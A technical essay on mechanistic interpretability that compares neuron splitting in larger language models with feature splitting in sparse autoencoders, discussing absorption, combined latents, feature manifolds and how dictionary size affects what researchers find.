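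Its score is the square of an activation's distance from the neuron's average, measured in standard deviations. The score depends more on how rarely a neuron fires than on what it fires for. An on/off neuron that fires on a share $p$ of tokens scores $(1-p)/p$ when it fires, which is 999 for one token in a thousand, whether or not those tokens have anything in common. If it split into sixteen neurons that each fired on a different sixteenth of those tokens, each would score about 16,000 when it fired but would be inactive on most of the text with the coarse label. A low score for "French" might therefore mean that French neurons had become either less selective or too specific for the label.

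Sampling random neurons also measures the share that are monosemantic, not how many there are. The largest Pythia model in this range has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. If the number of monosemantic neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.6, like Rosetta Neurons, the largest model would have more than nine times as many of them, yet a random sample of the same size would contain almost 80% fewer. So monosemantic neurons could become a smaller share of all neurons while a growing number of features had neurons of their own.

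The claim that suppressing monosemantic neurons helps is also disputed. Yan and colleagues found that training a model on human preferences made it more monosemantic by their measure, and that pushing features to be less correlated improved the results on three datasets.

### Splitting neurons on purpose

More neurons can help a network even if they don't represent finer concepts. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) split neurons deliberately while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Their simplest task has 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four, and the answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. They trained a network with eight neurons, replaced each neuron with two that divided its input connections between them, and continued training.

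The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting its neurons so that each group's inputs stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4%. Dividing the inputs at random raised it to 88.7%, almost half of that gain. A random division doesn't depend on the concepts, so this part of the improvement must come from reduced interference. Kong and colleagues calculate that a random split reduces the expected number of collisions between groups by a factor of about $2^7 = 128$. Two groups collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs are connected to it. If each new neuron keeps a random half of the inputs, the chance of this is $1/2^8$, but there are twice as many neurons in which it can happen.

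The experiment separates unrelated features that shared a neuron. It includes no coarse feature that could split into finer ones, so it supports the idea that extra neurons relieve superposition, but not the idea that they make concepts finer. The networks were also small, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Still, if neurons in a larger language model respond to fewer unrelated features, less interference may be enough to explain it.

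### When finer features predict better

Fine features are most useful when each one requires a different prediction. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data from 25 clusters, with a different input variable determining the answer in each cluster. Many neurons specialized in one cluster, even though the networks weren't given cluster labels. In networks with the common GELU activation function, 78% of the active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster, but fewer than half of those neurons got most of their activation from that cluster.

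This specialization made learning more efficient. With one or two clusters, the networks did about as well as a method that learns a single shared representation, but they outperformed it as the number of clusters grew. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that the number of examples a network needs can grow polynomially with the number of clusters, while for methods with a single shared representation it must grow faster than any polynomial.

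By this reasoning, the German example from 2022 is a good candidate for splitting. "Die" comes before feminine and plural nouns. A general German neuron can make all German words more likely, but it can't favour feminine nouns only after "die". The benefit is less obvious for hexadecimal, because in a random memory address one character gives little information about the next. But the networks in this study had a fixed size, so the result shows only that specialized neurons can be worth having.

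### Whether the coarse neuron has to go

A larger model could add finer neurons and keep the general one, even if the finer ones are better. In their example of text in capital letters, Gurnee and colleagues expected the finer neurons to make the general one unnecessary.

In an ideal split that is true. Suppose the parent's activation $a$ is exactly the sum of its children's activations $b_1, \dots, b_{16}$. Let the parent write the vector $o$ to the output and each child write $c_i$. Then

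$$a\,o + \sum_i b_i c_i = \sum_i b_i\,(o + c_i)$$

so the children can take over the parent's output and the network behaves exactly as before. But the model could just as well drop a child and keep the parent, because $b_{16}$ equals $a$ minus the other fifteen. Sixteen children, or one parent and fifteen children, use the same number of neurons and can produce the same outputs. A shortage of neurons gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

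Other pressures might decide whether the network keeps the parent neuron. Training usually penalizes large weights, which favours keeping the parent when the shared output $o$ is large, since the network then stores it once instead of sixteen times. A preference for few active neurons favours removing the parent, because then only one neuron has to fire on each token. The SoLU activation function in the 2022 models creates such a preference by making active neurons in a layer suppress one another, so coarse neurons might disappear more readily in those models than in ordinary ones.

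The parent neuron is also harder to replace if its children don't cover every case it handles. For example, a general capitals neuron is still useful in a model that has neurons for abbreviations and Python constants but none for shouting.

French is the coarse feature with the most evidence, and it still seems to have a neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. When Wang and colleagues switched off a French neuron in that model, the loss rose on French but not noticeably on languages such as Dutch and Greek. The neuron may respond to only some French text. If it responds to French text in general, French had not split at that size, even if the model also had finer French neurons.

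## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and how far the comparison holds

Researchers know much more about feature splitting, a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), than about neuron splitting. An SAE is a separate network trained on the activations of a trained language model to try to separate features that the model stores in superposition. In feature splitting, the SAE grows while the language model stays the same.

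### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has a dictionary of learned directions, often many more than the layer has neurons. Given a layer's activations $x$ on one token, it computes

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction and $f_i$ says how strongly it is present. Together they make up one latent. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, biases $b_i$ and $c$, and directions $d_i$ to minimize

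$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making its latents sparser, by pairing tiny activations with long directions. The objective has no term for the language model's predictions.

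### From one base64 latent to many

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting". They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. For example, the SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

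The three latents together covered the original latent's tokens. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave less weight to digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is rarely followed by another. The third latent was harder to explain until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It seemed to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Its strongest examples, unlike those of the other two, contained stretches that decode to readable characters.

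This case clearly resembles the hexadecimal neuron of 2022, but the base64 latents don't divide their inputs as neatly as a split by the sixteen hexadecimal characters would, because whether a string encodes text has little to do with whether the current token is a letter or a digit.

Bricken and colleagues also linked latents from different dictionaries when their activations were similar enough, starting from three latents for technical writing in the smallest dictionary. Some latents split in the larger dictionaries, but others merged, so the refinement is not a tree, and a fine latent could have more than one parent.

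Splitting continues in much larger dictionaries. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts an Anthropic example in which a dictionary of 1 million latents had one "San Francisco" latent, a dictionary of 4 million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The same paper examined five coffee latents from a single SAE, using words chosen to fit each latent's description. The descriptions were a poor guide to telling the latents apart, so finely worded labels are weak evidence of equally fine distinctions.

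### Fine features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model contains the fine features, packed closely together because they have similar effects on the output. A small dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so its latents represent whole clusters instead. On this view, a dictionary that kept growing would eventually have a latent for each true feature.

Demian Till argued in 2024 that a large enough SAE should instead represent combinations of features, and Dorrell (2026) takes up this argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. For example, the model might have one feature for the word "the" and another for topology, and the SAE might add a latent for "the" in texts about topology. The model's own units are still the two simpler features, even though the added latent looks like a refinement.

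The sparsity penalty favours combining features that are active together into one latent. Suppose the features $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, have length 1, and are both active, so that $x = u + v$. Two latents, one for each feature, each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs $x$ equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The combined latent lowers the penalty by 29% without adding any information.

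The combined latent does take up a place in the dictionary that the SAE could otherwise use for a feature it doesn't yet represent. With $\lambda = 0.1$, and allowing for the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the combined latent reduces the loss by about 0.056 each time $u$ and $v$ occur together. A latent for a missing feature of length 1 reduces it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The combined latent is therefore the better use of the place only if the combination is at least 16 times as common as the missing feature, which it usually isn't when the dictionary is small. As the dictionary grows, the features still missing get rarer, and latents for combinations of common features start to reduce the loss more.

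*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active latents. This doesn't remove the incentive, because a combined latent frees one of the allowed places for another latent.

Both accounts predict clusters of similar latents, since fine features with similar effects would lie close together, and so would combinations that share a component. The latents' effects on predictions don't show which account is right either. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" more likely, while a finer latent for "the" in machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". SAE training doesn't use these effects, so they are good evidence that the model makes the distinction. But separate features for "the" and for machine learning could produce the same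 predictions.

### General latents with holes

*A is for Absorption* describes feature absorption, which is evidence that the penalty can distort a dictionary. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent would have. Removing this latent makes the model worse at naming the word's first letter. If the researchers first take out the latent's "starts with S" component, removing the rest has no significant effect.

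The 2-versus-1.41 calculation applies here too, except that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, because "short" always starts with S. The SAE can therefore turn its existing "short" latent into a combination of the two features without using more dictionary space.

The researchers confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was active, even though the general feature was still present in the data. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption can happen even when the features are perpendicular, so it doesn't require superposition.

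Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows a latent for female words in a model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, it fires on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" and "Sue" have their own latents and the general one no longer fires on them. Someone who saw only the two dictionaries might conclude that the concept was breaking up, although the language model had not changed.

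Absorption also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that absorption got worse between 4,000 and 65,000 latents in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. That design requires nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, which protects general latents. So a general latent may disappear because of the SAE's design and not because of the model.

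### New latents and recombined ones

Some latents in a larger dictionary are new rather than splits of latents in a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one to another. A latent from the larger SAE carries new information if adding it to the smaller SAE improves reconstruction, and duplicates existing information if adding it makes reconstruction worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared the latents' directions instead and called a latent novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

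For GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The other 879 represent roughly the same information as the smaller dictionary, so most of the extra capacity seems to have gone to new information. Random variation between training runs probably explains little of this. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of equal size from different starting weights, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

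Some of the 879 latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect if they combined those latents. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

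This supports Till's account, but not decisively. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Splitting a direction into parts also doesn't show that the model computes with those parts. The same parts would appear if the model had a genuine Einstein feature whose effects overlapped with those of its features for other scientists, which is how Bricken and colleagues explain the clusters.

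A split may even reflect no finer structure at all. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Across a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. In this case, an SAE could keep splitting two features that have no parts.

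### Whether splitting ever stops

If the model has a finite set of fine features, the count should level off once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on networks with 64 neurons. The networks learned three small parity tasks, each of which asks whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. The researchers did not count latents directly. They took each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and computed

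$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ latents are equally active and is lower when a few dominate. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing through the largest dictionary, which had 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons.

This seems to contradict *A is for Absorption*, which found more splitting in sparser SAEs. But the studies measured different things. Bereska and colleagues also made each latent use the same weights to detect and reconstruct its feature, which may prevent absorption. The theory also explains the plateau. A new latent lowers the loss only if some activation vector still has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$. A stronger penalty raises this threshold, so the SAE leaves more small differences unexplained and stops splitting features earlier. A plateau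 can therefore occur because new latents would not reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty, even if the SAE has not found all of the model's features.

Dorrell shows that with a weak enough penalty and enough latents, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Suppose two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ reconstruct an activation vector together. By the triangle inequality,

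$$\|f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2\| \le f_1 + f_2$$

so one latent pointing straight at the result is never more expensive, and it is cheaper unless the two directions are identical. The same work proves that an ideal dictionary can't contain both a general feature and a specific one that occurs only with it, such as "dog" and "labrador", unless they point in exactly the same direction. It has to split the general feature or let the specific one absorb part of it. The disappearance of a general latent is then no evidence that the model lacks the general feature.

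Splitting could also come from features that vary continuously. GPT-2, for instance, arranges the days of the week in a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly by covering ever shorter arcs. These latents are pieces of a single feature, rather than separate fine features or combinations of simpler ones.

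The danger is that an SAE spends its latents on such pieces and misses rarer features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Real SAEs may not behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic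 but do not settle the question.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) pose the most direct challenge to all this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that larger SAEs recover more and more of a fixed list of features, starting with the most common. In SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models (which turn a text into a list of numbers), they found that many latents from small dictionaries persisted in all the larger ones. Large enough dictionaries contained both parent and child features.

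This finding seems to conflict with Dorrell's result, but the two may be compatible. Dorrell's proof concerns an ideal dictionary, which a real SAE may not reach. Whether they conflict may also depend on what counts as the same latent, since the "female words" latent that doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue" is still recognizably about female words. The finding is at least a reason not to assume that growing dictionaries always replace coarse latents with fine ones.

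### Comparing the two kinds of splitting

Neuron splitting and feature splitting produce similar-looking examples from quite different comparisons:

| | Neuron splitting | Feature splitting |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The language model | The SAE's dictionary |
| What stays fixed | The text, and ideally the training data | The language model and its activations |
| What rewards a split | Better next-token predictions | A lower reconstruction error or sparsity penalty |
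| What could mislead researchers | Poorly fitting labels, superposition, redundant neurons, differences between training runs | Combinations, absorption, pieces of continuous features |

Because the language model doesn't change, feature splitting can't show that larger models have finer features. If anything, the base64 case is a reason to doubt that inference, since a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons already distinguished letters, digits and encoded text. Likewise, if a small model already keeps the sixteen hexadecimal characters apart in superposition, a larger model with a neuron for each has more specific neurons but hasn't learned anything new about hexadecimal. Training SAEs on the small model would be one way to check whether it already separates them.

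Researchers read neurons directly, so neuron splitting can't be an artefact of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but it can still be an artefact of probing because a narrow neuron and a broad one can get the same score.

The different training objectives also matter, because predicting the next token can favour a shared neuron even when the features never occur together, while the squared error that SAEs minimize needn't. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a network with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is $\frac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

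Extending the example to three neurons, of which at most one can fire, gives something close to neuron splitting. The network can use a separate neuron for each of A, B and C and leave all three silent for D, so no neuron is shared and the loss falls to zero. But A and C could have shared a neuron just as well as A and B, so the example doesn't explain why a neuron would represent one coarse concept. That needs another explanation, such as similar effects on the output.

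### Dictionaries for models of different sizes

One could combine the two approaches by training equal-sized dictionaries on small and large models and checking whether the large model's latents are finer. *ScopeSAE* (2026) comes fairly close to this test. It applies one SAE method to four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and reports that the number of features grows steadily with model size. It presents this as evidence that larger models contain more separable factors.

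However, the comparison doesn't isolate splitting. Wider models were allowed more active latents at once, and the models came from two families. More than 97% of latents were in use on every model, so if the feature count means latents in use, it could hardly have grown without larger dictionaries. A higher count could also come entirely from new features rather than from splitting.

Any such study would need an estimate of how much dictionaries differ between models of the same size. Bricken and colleagues trained equal-sized SAEs on two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Latents are therefore easier to match across models than neurons are, but they are far from identical. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some mismatches are features the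 two dictionaries split differently.

Using the same dictionary size for both models also wouldn't make the comparison neutral. If the larger model has more features, a dictionary of the same size has to represent them more coarsely, which could hide the finer ones. But a larger dictionary would split features even if the model stayed the same. Researchers could instead train dictionaries of a range of sizes on each model and check whether the larger model's latents are finer at every size.
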